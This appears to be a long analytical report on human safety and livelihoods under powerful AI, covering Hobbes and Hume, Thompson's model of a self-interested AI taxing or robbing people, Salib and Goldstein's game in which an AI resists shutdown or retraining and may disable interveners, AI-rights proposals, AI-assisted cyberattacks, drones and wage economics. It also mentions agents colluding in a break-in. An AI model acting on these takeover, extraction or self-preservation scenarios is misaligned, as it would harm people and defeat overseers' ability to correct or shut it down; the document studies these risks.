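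Hobbes argued that the strong are always in danger from secret plots and from alliances of the weak, but a very capable AI might escape both. An AI with copies in several countries would survive the loss of any one of them. An alliance needs time and private communication, and an AI that could read most people's messages might break it up early. An AI that still needed human workers for electricity and spare parts would remain vulnerable to people, so Hobbes's argument applies for as long as that dependence lasts. The argument may also apply between machines. Several AIs of about equal power would each have a reason to agree to common rules, though those rules would protect people only if the AIs had a reason to include them.

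A century later, David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that property rules exist because they are useful, and that they are useful only in certain conditions. People would not need them if everything they wanted were as plentiful as air, and nobody would blame shipwreck survivors for ignoring them to save themselves. Hume then imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone regret mistreating them. Humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment, he thought, but not justice. The creatures could own nothing securely, would have to give up whatever humans wanted, and would have only human "compassion and kindness" to protect them.

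If machines greatly exceeded people in mind and body, humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures. They might keep their houses and savings for centuries, but only if the machines let them. The philosopher Brian Barry considered a similar case, in which humans meet a species with advanced technology. According to *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015), Barry concluded that on Hume's view justice would lapse immediately, even among humans. That seems too strong, since people could still help and hurt each other and would still have a use for rules.

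Hume wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above Native Americans as people are above animals, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". A mistaken belief in one's superiority can therefore be enough to end restraint. Hume also thought that women in many countries had escaped men's tyranny through persuasion and charm, although men as a group had the physical force to maintain it. This suggests that a weaker group can protect itself when the stronger one is divided and has personal ties to it. People might benefit in the same way from AIs that disagreed with each other or were loyal to particular humans.

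Many philosophers deny that justice depends on power. Someone who killed a newborn baby for convenience would be doing it an injustice, not just being unkind, even though the baby could not resist. Martha Nussbaum, whom Zagorac cites, objects that Hume's test leaves out people with disabilities, among others. If Nussbaum is right, a superintelligent AI would owe humans justice however weak they were.

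This objection is persuasive as a claim about what the AI ought to do, but less helpful as a prediction of what it would do. Babies are safe largely because adults protect them and would punish anyone who hurt them. If nobody could intervene, a baby would have the same rights but far less protection. An AI would respect the rights of powerless people only if it cared about justice, which depends on its aims, or if something else made restraint worthwhile. Zagorac doubts that kindness would protect people otherwise, because on Hume's account people feel sympathy for many others but act mainly for those close to them.

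Rough equality could also end among humans. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard points out that people today have similar enough minds to learn each other's languages and daily skills. He expects AI to change this, because the machines serving different people will differ greatly in ability. If wealth buys a larger artificial brain, and a larger brain earns more wealth, the gap will keep growing. The most intelligent would eventually use languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of social decisions. Hibbard thinks voters will insist on designs that stop AI from taking control of everyone. But he expects politics to favour machines allied with the rich and powerful, an alliance he considers the greatest danger.

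Whether the gap would grow depends on how much more the smarter machines earn. Suppose one person has twice another's wealth. The ratio of their wealth rises if the richer person's machines earn more than twice as much as the other's, and falls if they earn less than twice as much. Cheap, widely available models lower the ratio, and exclusive access to the best models raises it. Hibbard gives no figures to show which effect is larger.

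### Thompson's model of a self-interested AI

An AI might hold back even if it cared nothing for justice or kindness. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines one that wants to make as many paper clips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, and people own the zinc. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Let *S* be what it gains from a theft that goes unpunished, *E* what it gains from trade, and −*P* what it gets if people punish the theft. Then

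*S* > *E* > −*P*

After a theft, people choose whether to punish the AI, which might mean fines, limits on compute or cutting off internet access. Punishing also causes them losses, so they will do it only if they would lose less than by letting the theft go. The AI can work this out in advance, so it trades when the threat is credible and steals when it is not. If people would lose 10 from a theft and 15 from punishing it, for example, the threat is empty even though they are able to carry it out. An AI could exploit this by stealing small amounts often, unless people were willing to take a loss on early punishments to discourage later thefts.

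Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas and people can move there. Taking everything yields *S* once. People then leave, and the AI collects only a smaller amount, *s*, in each later year. Taking a moderate amount, *T*, persuades them to stay. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the present value to the AI of one unit that it will receive next year. Moderation is worth *T*/(1 − δ) in total and robbery is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), so moderation is at least as good when

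δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

A patient AI, meaning one with a high δ, holds back. People still do badly, because the AI takes part of what they make and gives them nothing in return. Thompson assumes that even the smaller amount *s* is worth more to the AI than honest trade, so in this version it never trades.

The option to leave protects people only if a rival would take less from them and their own ruler cannot stop them from going. Leaving is harder for a farmer, who cannot take his land, than for a programmer, who keeps her skills. Rulers can also close the border, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after about three million people had left. Rival AIs might also collude. The OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 break-in colluded, although they all came from one developer and were hardly rivals.

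Thompson next considers a single AI with no rivals, using an argument from the economist Mancur Olson. A bandit passing through a village does best by taking everything, but one who controls the village permanently does better by taxing it, because villagers who keep part of the harvest will plant again. The same inequality applies, and *s* is low because ruined people produce little. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. It might even commit to fixed taxes and fair procedures so that people would invest more.

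Thompson applies this reasoning to slavery too, arguing that a patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education if that increased their output over time. But on many Caribbean sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, deaths outnumbered births, and owners replaced the dead by buying more captives. An owner's interest in keeping a workforce did not protect any particular worker, least of all where replacements were cheap.

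In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI deals with people only once and has no stake in their future. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, robbing them is worth less to the AI than ignoring them, which is worth *I*. The AI can also pay now for zinc that people will make later, a trade worth *E* to it when the zinc arrives. If β is the present value of a unit that arrives after this delay, the AI pays in advance when β*E* ≥ *I*. With *E* at 50 and *I* at 20, it pays as long as β is at least 0.4. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

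Payment in advance works because nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet, so it doesn't protect existing assets such as land, metal and power stations. The AI in the model also cannot force people to work, although a ruler that nobody can resist would presumably consider threats before payment.

Thompson concludes that the worst result requires three things at once:

- People cannot credibly punish the AI.
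- They cannot leave.
- The AI is short-sighted.

These conditions are narrower than those implied by the common assumption that a powerful, misaligned AI would take everything. But the argument also holds only if people have something the AI cannot get more easily without them.

### A worked case

Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that people work a piece of land and produce 100 units a year. An AI that controls the land can take all 100 units once, after which the people can produce nothing more, or it can take 40 units every year. If the AI values a unit next year at a fraction δ of a unit this year, taking 40 every year is worth 40/(1 − δ) units to it, which is more than 100 whenever δ is above 0.6. The AI therefore holds back if δ is 0.9, because restraint is worth 400 units, but takes everything if δ is 0.5, because restraint is worth only 80.

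An AI that could last a long time may still have a low δ. Suppose it cares about next year as much as this year but expects a 50% chance each year that a rival will replace it or people will shut it down. A unit due next year is worth only 0.5 to it now, so it takes everything now. The threat of shutdown can deter theft if people shut the AI down only when it steals, but an AI that expects to be shut down whatever it does has more reason to steal.

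Human rulers have behaved this way. King Leopold II of Belgium had sole control of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908, and his agents forced villagers to gather wild rubber and killed or mutilated many who fell short. Growers elsewhere were planting rubber trees that would undercut wild rubber, which gave Leopold a reason to extract as much as possible while prices were high.

Once machines can use the land well enough without people, no amount of patience makes restraint the better choice for the AI. Suppose the AI removes the people, takes their 100 units in the first year, and runs the land with machines from then on. The table shows the lowest δ at which restraint would still leave the AI better off.

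| What machines could earn from the land each year | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 or more | Restraint never pays |

If machines could earn 60 a year, the AI would get 100 in the first year and 60 in every later year by removing people, compared with 40 a year from taxing them. Removal would bring in more every year, so the AI would not hold back, however patient it was. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that *T* is greater than *s*.

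In this example, people make 100 units from the land and machines earn only 60. People still lose the land because the AI counts only what it receives, and they keep 60 of their 100 units. They could offer a tax of 61, which would satisfy an extremely patient AI (δ of at least 0.975) and leave them with 39 units. They would survive if they could live on that and keep producing as much as before.

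Thompson expects people to remain useful because a superintelligent AI would have better things to do than mine zinc, and would leave such work to them. Whether human work would keep its value this way is a separate economic question. The argument is weaker for land than for labour, because an AI could leave all the farming to people and still want their fields for solar panels.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might pay it to stop, but only if they had something it wanted. Machines cannot yet run farms, mines or chip factories alone, so the figure in the table's first column is close to zero for most of what people do. It will rise as robots improve, and it could pass the critical level for some kinds of land but not others.

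### Contract and property rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law to make peace more beneficial. They start from the fact that an AI is legally its developer's property. A company that finds its AI somewhat misaligned will want to switch it off or retrain it, because a better-aligned replacement would be more valuable. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. It can also expect governments to side with the company, so it has a reason to disable anyone who might intervene.

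Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and AI as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoff values are arbitrary, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

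Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gives 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though peace would have given each of them 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects to be shut down.

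Salib and Goldstein show that a right not to be deleted is a fragile remedy. They model it as a transfer of 1,500 to the AI when people exploit it and it obeys, which leaves people with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 to obey and people would be left with at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone. People also give up more the better such a right protects the AI, so the AI would have grounds to doubt that they would keep honouring it.

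Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can, but they do not think AIs need political rights. People might, for instance, provide compute in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain from each deal, and over many deals the gains could exceed anything either could seize by force. An AI with property would also have something a court could take, so fines would begin to deter it.

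Courts can enforce a contract to deliver medicine, but they could not enforce a promise not to wipe out the other side, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because nobody would be left to sue. Peace would have to depend on the value of future trade, which is enough only if each side trusts the other not to attack. Suppose that trade adds 2,500 to what each side gets from mutual peace in the table, raising it to 5,500. Each side then does better by keeping the peace with a peaceful partner than by attacking it for 5,000. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0.

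That trust would be hard to build between parties whose relative strength was changing quickly. The proposal is meant for moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a war. An AI that was sure of winning and needed nothing from people would gain little from a contract with them. Salib and Goldstein expect people to stay useful to AIs for longer than many assume, which again depends on the market value of human work.

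One objection is that property would make AIs more powerful. A system could earn money for ten years, buy compute and robots, and then attack from a stronger position. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law could forbid AIs from gathering too much power and punish those that tried. That would work only while people could still enforce the penalty, the same condition Thompson places on trade.

It is also unclear which AI would hold the rights, because a system can make thousands of copies of itself, merge with others or disappear. Fining the wrong copy would deter nobody. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests a new kind of company, the A-corp, run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. It would hold the money and compute, and it could act only by using a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that had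 the same goals, because any other system might take the assets. Companies that chose badly would tend to fail. This is a plausible account of how stable, accountable groups could form, but it depends on AIs being unable to get compute outside these companies, for example by stealing it.

Some well-known figures, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that giving AIs rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that it would not do so under US law. They distinguish deleting an AI from suspending it while safely storing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The law already allows humans, who have full rights, to be quarantined or detained before trial, so it could allow AIs to be suspended. The problem would not arise if AIs had only the kind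 of rights corporations have, because a state can dissolve a corporation.

This answers the legal worry well, but it makes Salib and Goldstein's bargain less attractive to the AI, because a system that knows the state can dissolve or suspend it has less to gain from keeping the peace. Alexander and Simon would reply that a cooperative AI is easier to switch off than one that fights back. They do not support such rights for current models and offer their analysis as a fallback in case someone builds systems that qualify.

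*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and of the compute they need to exist. An AI could rely on that promise more, but courts could no longer punish it by taking that compute, one of the strongest penalties available. The paper argues that AIs would stay loyal to the arrangement partly because it would protect them from each other. But AIs could get the same protection from an agreement among themselves that excluded people.

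Full human rights would raise another difficulty, which *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes for systems that might or might not be persons. People who deny these systems rights may be treating persons as disposable property, but if they grant full rights, even a safety test that exposes an AI to invented situations might count as a violation. Salib and Goldstein avoid part of this dilemma because their case for contract and property rights depends on how AIs behave, not on whether they are conscious.

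AI companies have little reason to adopt the proposal voluntarily. A company owns everything its AI produces, and the proposal would require it to let the AI keep a share. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company gets the full benefit of shutting down or replacing a misaligned AI, while everyone else shares the danger that the AI will fight back. Governments would therefore have to impose the rights by law, probably against the wishes of the companies that control the most capable AIs.

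## Personal safety when other people command machines

An AI can also hurt people because somebody tells it to. Without AI, the secret plots and alliances that Hobbes described are hard to arrange. A plotter needs skill, time, and accomplices who will neither refuse nor reveal the plot. A machine that follows orders can supply the skill and time and replace the accomplices.

The effect on personal safety depends on how many people have such machines. If nearly everyone does, people become more equal in Hobbes's sense of being able to kill one another, so any stranger is more dangerous than before. If only a few do, they can threaten the rest at little risk to themselves.

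### Skill, labour and accomplices

Lack of skill has limited even well-funded killers. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack injured thousands and killed just over a dozen people, a small number for a weapon that governments had developed to use against armies. An AI that filled the gaps in a group's knowledge would weaken this limit, though the group would still need materials and somewhere to work unnoticed.

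Fraud needs no special materials, so machines have changed it sooner. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% of those who got a generic message clicked on its link, compared with 54% for messages written by human experts and the same share for messages that an AI had researched and written by itself. Unlike the experts, the AI could write to thousands of people almost as easily as to one. The experiment measured only clicks, the first step of a fraud, and not whether people would hand over money.

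Machines can also replace human accomplices. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of several colleagues, including the chief financial officer. A gang would once have needed convincing actors for this fraud, and any of them could have gone to the police.

Surveillance has needed more labour than either. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and an even larger number of informants. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could do some of this work. They asked models to guess personal details, such as income and place of residence, from people's Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. A government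 could use this method on a whole population, and an abusive former partner could use it on one person.

Cheap labour also changes who is worth attacking. An attacker expects to gain from a target when

*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the amount the attacker would take and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud works on one target in 100 and that each attempt takes $200 of a skilled criminal's time. Only people with more than $20,000 to steal are worth approaching. If a machine cuts the cost to $1, anyone with more than $100 is. Many people have been safe partly because robbing them individually was not worth the trouble, and they would lose that protection without having done anything differently.

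### What decides the balance of attack and defence

Defenders can use the same abilities. A model that finds a flaw in a program can report it to its maker, whose fix then protects every user who installs it. According to a report described in *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, attack and repair are in a race whose outcome depends on which side uses the tools better.

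Attackers currently have an advantage, according to Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Martin (2026) summarises his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A break-in either works or fails, and AI does well with such clear feedback. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded. They also work on live systems, where a bad fix can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem.

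A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck was more hopeful in July 2026, judging that AI had so far helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The two views are compatible, because AI may be very good at finding flaws for defenders while installing the fixes remains slow human work.

Faster attacks make the speed of repair especially important. Suppose attackers use a flaw to break into ten organisations a day until everyone has installed the fix 30 days later, for a total of 300. If AI triples the attackers' pace and halves the repair time, they break into 450. Defenders have to speed up by the same factor as attackers to keep the total from rising. The report that APNIC describes found that software makers were fixing more flaws in each release but not releasing updates any more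 often.

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest hacking models. In August, McKay's *OpenAI Exec* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Mythos were open only to vetted partners. Restrictions are much harder to maintain once a tool is public. ARTEX, a free program for testing computer defences, came out in July 2026, and criminals were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Hacker News, cites a search that found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first turned up after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but taking the program down did not stop it from spreading.

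### What cyberattack figures show

For most of 2026, AI found more flaws without a matching rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that UK officials still held this view on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that since September it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's explanation that attackers were combining software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness. The tools worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failures and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might not be. It said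 that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

This is reassuring about the attacks of autumn 2026, but less so about later ones. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

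The largest published numbers are from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports 2,094 incidents from 1 April to 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Companies reported 830 of them in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, five times September's rate.

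The leaks exposed about 260 million personal records, roughly twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the total counts many people more than once and leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. Nippon.com says only that many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI. One attack can also affect many companies, so the number of reported breaches can rise much faster than the number of attacks. In November, attackers breached a single customer-data service, which affected about 2,200 companies according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

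On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of any kind, not for machines that exceed people. According to the warning, attackers have used AI since at least October to automate most stages of a break-in, against targets around the world that include government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. The warning is good evidence that such attacks occur, but it gives no count of incidents, so it is poor evidence of how common they are.

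People can easily blame AI for failures it didn't cause. In November, a series of failures hit Microsoft services, American banks and air traffic in the same week that the FBI first warned about ARTEX. Several had ordinary technical causes, and *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) notes that no evidence linked the outages to the tool.

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports VulnCheck figures showing that the public catalogue of software flaws had grown by between 97,000 and 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,370 if the same share applied in both years.

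Other counts differ on how fast exploitation is growing. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found only 10% more newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year than in the previous six months. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found an increase of almost 100%. The two counts may use different periods and definitions. VulnCheck also found that the median time between a flaw being published and first known to be exploited had fallen from 120 days to 80, which leaves owners less time to install a fix. The Japanese breaches could still surge while the share of flaws exploited held steady, because attackers can keep using old flaws and stolen passwords.

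These figures don't measure how many people were injured or impoverished. A flaw may harm nobody or millions, and a leaked address does no damage until someone uses it. Harm to individuals usually comes later, through fraud or the failure of a service they rely on. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack led two hospital trusts to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and one of them later found that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in that attack, but faster and cheaper attacks would make such cases more likely.

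### Armed drones and autonomous weapons

Drones have made physical attacks easier in some of the ways that AI has made cyberattacks easier. A small drone with an explosive costs a few hundred dollars and lets its operator kill from several kilometres away. States use these drones, and so do criminal groups such as Mexican drug cartels, which have dropped explosives on rivals, soldiers and villages.

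Most of the evidence on casualties comes from Ukraine. In March 2025 a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee estimated that drones caused about 70% of military casualties on both sides. This is an informed guess from one side, since neither army publishes full records. Figures for civilians are firmer. UN monitors verified that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, more than twice the total for 2024 and about a quarter of all civilian casualties they recorded.

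People still choose most targets. A typical attack drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it. Increasingly, software steers the last stretch after the pilot picks a target, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the person being targeted. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Novice pilots benefit most because the software makes up for their lack of skill.

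Evidence of weapons that choose human targets by themselves is thin. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode. Full autonomy would remove the need for a pilot for each drone, so one person could launch hundreds. It would also remove the pilot's opportunity to refuse. (What happens to politics when armies no longer need soldiers is a separate matter.)

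Having a human decide when to fire does little to protect civilians if that person wants to kill them. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked people on foot, in cars and in ambulances, and that these killings were crimes against humanity. The operators could see whom they were attacking. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might behave better than soldiers because they would not fire out of fear or revenge. That could be true of an army that wants to spare civilians, but it would not protect people from an army that attacks them deliberately, as in Kherson.

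The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, but no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 in a forum that works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three opposed. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. A treaty wouldn't directly bind cartels or lone killers, but it could make autonomous weapons harder for them to buy.

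Defence against drones is improving too. Ukraine has sometimes shot down long-range attack drones with missiles that cost millions of dollars, but it has begun to use interceptors that cost a few thousand. The drones themselves cost tens of thousands or more. Protecting someone walking to a shop is harder, because the defence has to be wherever that person goes.

### Whether safety would depend on wealth

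Rich people can pay for guards, secure buildings, private monitoring of their accounts and experts to repair the damage after an attack. If machines make attacks cheap, these advantages matter more, and visible protection may send attackers to someone else. The same loss also hurts a poorer victim more. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted a growing divide between organisations that could keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that could not. This divide affects even careful people, because their safety depends on hospitals, employers and shops whose security they do not control.

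Private protection sometimes helps everyone. In 1998, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so theft fell generally, and buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. People will therefore buy too little of this kind of protection if they have to pay for it themselves, which is a standard argument for public subsidy.

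Public protection is particularly well suited to software. Finding a flaw is expensive, but copying the fix costs almost nothing, so a government that pays for the search can protect rich and poor users alike. Governments can also decide who bears the losses from fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to a limit of £85,000. The rule covers customers whatever their wealth, and it gives banks a reason to stop fraud that customers could not detect themselves.

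Existing public protection falls well short of this. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but it is not meant for individual households. Japan's government was still drawing up emergency measures at the end of October, after the surge had begun. In Kherson the authorities have hung nets over roads to catch drones. The nets protect rich and poor drivers alike, but only on the roads that have them. A government that cannot afford such measures, or does not care to protect a particular group, would leave people with only the protection they could buy themselves.

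## Whether human work could still pay for food and shelter

Most people pay for food, shelter and whatever protection they can afford out of wages. Wages also matter to the bargains that might restrain a stronger party, because Henry Thompson's self-interested AI and the contracting AIs that Salib and Goldstein propose would trade with people only while people had something worth buying. Human work would still have some value if machines could do every job, because an extra worker would still add something to output. Economists who take AGI seriously disagree about whether that would be enough to live on.

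### How more labour lowers the wage

In a competitive market, an employer pays about what one more hour of work adds to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. An employer who paid more would lose money on the last hour, and one who paid less would lose workers to a rival. Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, used this rule to argue that AGI could push human wages below subsistence, the least that keeps a person alive. Barnett starts from a standard formula for the output of a whole economy:

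Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The wage is the rate at which output rises with labour:

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

Because *a* is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage unless something else grows too. Barnett counts AGIs as labour because by definition they can do whatever a worker does, so adding them increases L while land stays fixed.

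Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

| What grows a thousandfold | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 63 times higher | Falls by 94% |
| Labour and capital | 500 times higher | Falls by half |
| Labour and capital, while technology doubles | 1,000 times higher | Unchanged |
| Capital alone | 8 times higher | 8 times higher |

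The last row covers a common objection to Barnett, that AI is a machine and should be counted in K. The result depends on whether it is counted there. A power loom needed someone to mind it, so more looms made each minder more productive. AI that needs a person to check its output, as the best models still did in Epoch's office tests in October 2026, has some of the same effect. Barnett's version applies to AI systems that can work without a person.

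The formula fits what happened in England after the Black Death of 1348–49. The plague killed a third or more of the population but left the farmland intact, and real wages roughly doubled over the following century. AGI would have the opposite effect because it would add workers but no land.

Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, because AGIs would also do research and build factories, but is pessimistic about the long run. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such growth has to stop eventually, while land stays scarce. This is a good argument that technology can't offset scarcity forever, but it has little bearing on this century. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within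 100. These odds are a personal judgement and don't come from the formula.

In an economy with only human workers, wages could not stay below subsistence, because people would starve or leave, labour would become scarce, and pay would recover. AGIs remove that floor, because if a machine costs less to run than a person costs to feed, employers can keep adding machines after wages have fallen too low for anyone to live on. Barnett adds that people need not starve, since they may have income besides wages.

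### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even if machines do everything better, people will nearly always have a comparative advantage in something. Many people cite this as a reason not to worry, but a comparative advantage does not guarantee enough pay to live on.

Suppose a machine can draw 1,000 building plans or sort 100 parcels in an hour, and a person can draw one plan or sort ten parcels. If the person spends an hour sorting, the machine can spend six fewer minutes on parcels and draw 100 more plans. If the person draws instead, the gain is only one plan. So the person should sort parcels, and the person and the machine's owner can both benefit.

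Now suppose anyone can rent as many of these machines as they like for $1 an hour. Each machine sorts 100 parcels an hour, so competition pushes the price of sorting down to one cent a parcel. The person, who sorts 10 parcels an hour, earns 10 cents an hour, or $1 for a ten-hour day. That is 100 times the tenth of a cent an hour they would earn drawing plans, because sorting is their comparative advantage, but a day's pay is still too little to buy dinner.

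Whether human work could still pay for food and shelter depends on how easily people can get more machines. If only a few existed and nobody could build another, machine time would be so valuable that a person who saved a machine six minutes of work might earn a good living. Textbook examples of trade usually hold the number of workers on each side fixed. That assumption is reasonable for two countries, since neither can double its workforce in a month, but much less so for software, which people can copy until they run short of chips or electricity.

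Employers might not pay people even the 10 cents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this possibility in a June 2026 interview with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Philip Trammell of Epoch. Patel said that fitting a person in becomes expensive once firms have organised production around machines that work thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed, and added that one slow or unreliable step can spoil the whole product. An employer might therefore refuse human help even if it were free.

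### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief thought machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased the demand for horses. Railways took over long-distance haulage, but horses still carted goods to and from the station, so towns needed more of them. The internal combustion engine, however, could eventually do almost everything a horse did, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by about 85% from its peak.

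Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, but each one had to produce at least as much as it cost to keep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but they also needed stables, vets and some of the farmer's time. Growing feed for horses and mules also took up roughly a quarter of American cropland around 1915, and a farmer who bought a tractor could sell crops from those fields instead.

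Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer who has argued with Barnett about this, thinks the comparison with horses fails because people and AIs are imperfect substitutes. Engines were better than horses by about the same margin at every job. AI might be 1,000 times better than a person at programming but only twice as good at something else, so people can specialise where AI's advantage is smaller. Economists measure how easily one kind of worker replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes and a little under 2 between workers with and without degrees. Tabarrok doubts that AIs could replace people more easily than people replace each other.

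If Tabarrok is right about this, Barnett's result reverses. In the same formula, with capital and land fixed, adding 999 AI workers for each human one cuts the human wage by 94% if the two are perfect substitutes. If their elasticity of substitution is 2 (combining H human workers and M machine workers as (√H + √M)²), the human wage doubles.

But an hour of human work would then be worth about 32 hours of AI work, and the ratio would keep rising as AIs multiplied. It can't keep rising if AIs can do every human job, because nobody will pay more for an hour of human work than for the AI time needed to do the same work. The figure for graduates and non-graduates is therefore a reasonable guide to AI that can't do some jobs, but a poor one to AGI.

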